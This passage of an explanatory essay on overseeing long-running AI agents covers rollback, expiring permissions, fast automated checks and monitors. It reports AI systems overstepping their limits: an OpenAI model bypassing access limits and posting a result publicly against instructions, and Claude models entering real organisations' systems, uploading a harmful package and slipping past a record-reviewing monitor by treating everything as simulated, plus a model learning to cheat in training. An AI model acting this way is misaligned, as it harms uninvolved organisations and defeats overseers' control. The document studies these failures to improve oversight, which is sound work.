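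Developers can release agents in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first gave a few staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that earlier tests had not revealed, including getting around limits on its access. OpenAI paused its use, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

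### Undo

In 2024, Patil and colleagues proposed letting agents act first and having people check the results afterwards. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to read the code that would produce it. Their prototype, GoEX, could undo some actions, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it. For actions it couldn't undo, it relied on "damage confinement", restricting the agent's access so that a mistake stayed tolerable.

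Later systems have automated more of this. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that prepares a counteracting action for each step and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. Before carrying out an action, *POLAR* itself looks for a way to reverse it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs actions and undoes the latest first, without relying on the language model to work out the recovery. Such features are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep running and remembering, and only 27 included any way to roll back.

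Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They put 333 in the class for tools that need no undoing, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched, and nearly all the others changed to a less reversible class.

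They set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

The longer people take to notice a mistake, the less likely these conditions are to hold. Suppose an agent damages a shared document at 11 p.m., a colleague adds a page at 6 a.m., and the owner restores the old version at 7 a.m. Restoring it removes both the mistake and the colleague's page. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy always erased later work. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

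Undoing an action can't make people forget what they have seen. OpenAI told its long-running model to post a result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model also published it on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several people competing on the same benchmark had already seen it and went on to use its method in their own entries. Although this disclosure did little harm, a customer's private data would have been just as impossible to take back.

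### Permission that expires

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires a time limit when a model acts alone (OpenAI, 2025). Before starting, the model and its user need a shared understanding of which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, the assistant proposes to spend at most $4,000 on a business trip to London and to finish the bookings within 24 hours.

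Every such "scope of autonomy" must include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the model must stop acting until somebody confirms a new scope. The model may not exceed the scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest, and any sub-agents must keep to the same limits and obey requests to stop.

If an agent's permission expires on a timer, the agent must stop unless a person renews it. Unlike a stop button, which someone has to press, the timer therefore protects against mistakes that nobody has noticed. It doesn't prevent harm before it runs out, and people may renew permissions as automatically as they approve other requests. The agent also needs time to reach a safe state before its permission ends, or it may leave a task half done.

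How long a permission should last depends on how long people are away. A two-hour limit reduces the shop's possible loss to $4,000, but the agent can't order anything for the remaining six hours of the night. A good compromise is to let the agent place orders for only the first two hours but keep reading and drafting until morning.

The Model Spec states how a model should behave but doesn't guarantee that it will, so a timer is more reliable if the platform cancels the agent's passwords and access keys when time runs out. OpenAI suggests recording the permitted tools, end time and maximum cost in a structured form so that the platform can enforce them.

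### Checks that run at machine speed

A person watching closely may need several seconds to spot a problem and stop a machine. That is too slow for a robot walking towards somebody, and a language model may be too slow as well. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested models that had to follow five safety rules when choosing a humanoid robot's actions. For example, the robot had to stop if its camera disconnected, and to move at no more than 30% of full speed when a person was within a metre.

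The researchers allowed 500 milliseconds for the camera rule. Three models that ran over the internet took far longer to deal with a typical command:

| Model | Median time per command | Time within which 95% of commands finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |

A small model on a local computer took a median of 1.26 seconds, still two and a half times the 500-millisecond limit, and it broke the safety rules 156 times in 500 commands. A robot moving at a walking speed of one metre a second covers half a metre in 500 milliseconds and five metres in five seconds.

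These times cover a whole command, including every sensor check, so a model might send a stop signal sooner. The models were also small or older, and most of the tests used text and invented sensor readings. Still, the researchers make a good case for having simple programs on the robot enforce urgent rules. Such a program only has to compare a distance with a limit, which takes very little time and needs no judgement. The language model can then handle slower decisions that are hard to reduce to a number, such as how to hand somebody a knife.

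The robot also needs a separate program to keep the model from getting stuck. In one early run, Gemini sent the "stop" command hundreds of times without finishing its answer, which left the robot unresponsive. The researchers then limited each turn to 20 commands, and later runs reached that limit 21 times.

Software agents need fast checks for the same reason, so that a program can pause the agent while its overseer is still working out what an alarm means. OpenAI's monitor, for example, follows the whole series of actions, can pause the session, and leaves the user to decide whether to continue. Each false alarm can leave the agent idle until somebody answers. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

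### When Claude models entered real systems

In 2026, Anthropic found that several Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each test gave the model a fictional target and a piece of hidden information to find. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three cases to April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models, and had found all three cases by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

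The first search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had happened that January. The runs involved each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so all of them had ended long before anyone knew. Responding in a minute instead of an hour would have made no difference, because nobody had noticed anything to respond to.

Automatic checks were much faster. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public code library. The library's security system removed it within an hour, but 15 outside computers had already installed it. The model took 1,881 actions in that run and was preparing another harmful package when the session's time limit stopped it. That limit was far too long to prevent the harm.

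Restricted access was the first limit to fail. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration. The prompts did not specify which systems the models had to leave alone. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests had finished.

The models' judgement failed as well. In July, Anthropic regarded the cases mainly as operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the evidence to separate copies of the same model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1%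 of its actions.

Another experiment bears directly on slow oversight. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to keep to the systems named in the task:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

These replays started from a run that had already gone wrong, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary work. They still suggest that instructions given to an agent before its user goes to bed are a poor substitute for limits that a separate program enforces overnight.

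Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it discovered the problem. It has since added a monitor that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. It also moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to check that isolation before every test, state the permitted targets and monitor runs live. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently.

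Anthropic reports that the new monitor reliably catches this behaviour, but it built the monitor after the incidents, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a different kind of failure. Anthropic also tested a separate monitor that reviews records afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the share rose to about 50%. A monitor should therefore be able to judge an agent's actions without relying on the agent's explanation.

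### How agents differ from rovers

Perseverance can damage itself or waste a sol, but there is nobody on Mars to harm. These incidents show that a software agent with internet access can affect people and organisations that never agreed to its work and don't know it exists. Their systems can also change without warning, and the agent's owner has no authority to restore them.

Perseverance's planner may reschedule activities but not invent new ones, and keep-out zones limit where the rover can drive. A general-purpose agent often has many more tools, and it can write its own programs and combine tools in ways nobody listed. *Agent-Native Applications* explains that an ordinary program's code largely limits what it normally does, whereas an agent's choices vary with its context and may occasionally include unsafe actions that are hard to anticipate. The paper therefore proposes specifying the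 permitted behaviour separately and enforcing it from outside the agent.

For many agents, however, a long response delay results from a staffing decision. A company can pay someone to be on duty at night, although it can't shorten a radio signal's journey to Mars. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness, and one team can serve many agents. If that team stopped the shop's agent within ten minutes of its first bad order, the possible loss would be about $333, less than the $1,000 cap allows.

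Developers can easily copy software, test it and restore an earlier version, which may outweigh some of these risks. Rover engineers can simulate a drive, but they can't repeat a real one over the same untouched ground. Anthropic could replay the incidents from chosen moments, change the evidence and try newer models in the same situations. It also searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found no others as serious. In February 2026, it discarded three days of a model's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat, and resumed from an earlier copy.

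This is a good reason to expect software agents to improve faster than spacecraft did, but simulated tests have limits. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only in runs where they stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave in a real system.

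Restoring an earlier version of an agent also leaves the effects of its actions in place. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back an agent's context (the information it is working with), but can reverse only some of its effects on the world. Copying an agent can increase the harm. If 1,000 shops use the same faulty agent, each with a $1,000 cap, they could lose a total of $1 million in half an hour.
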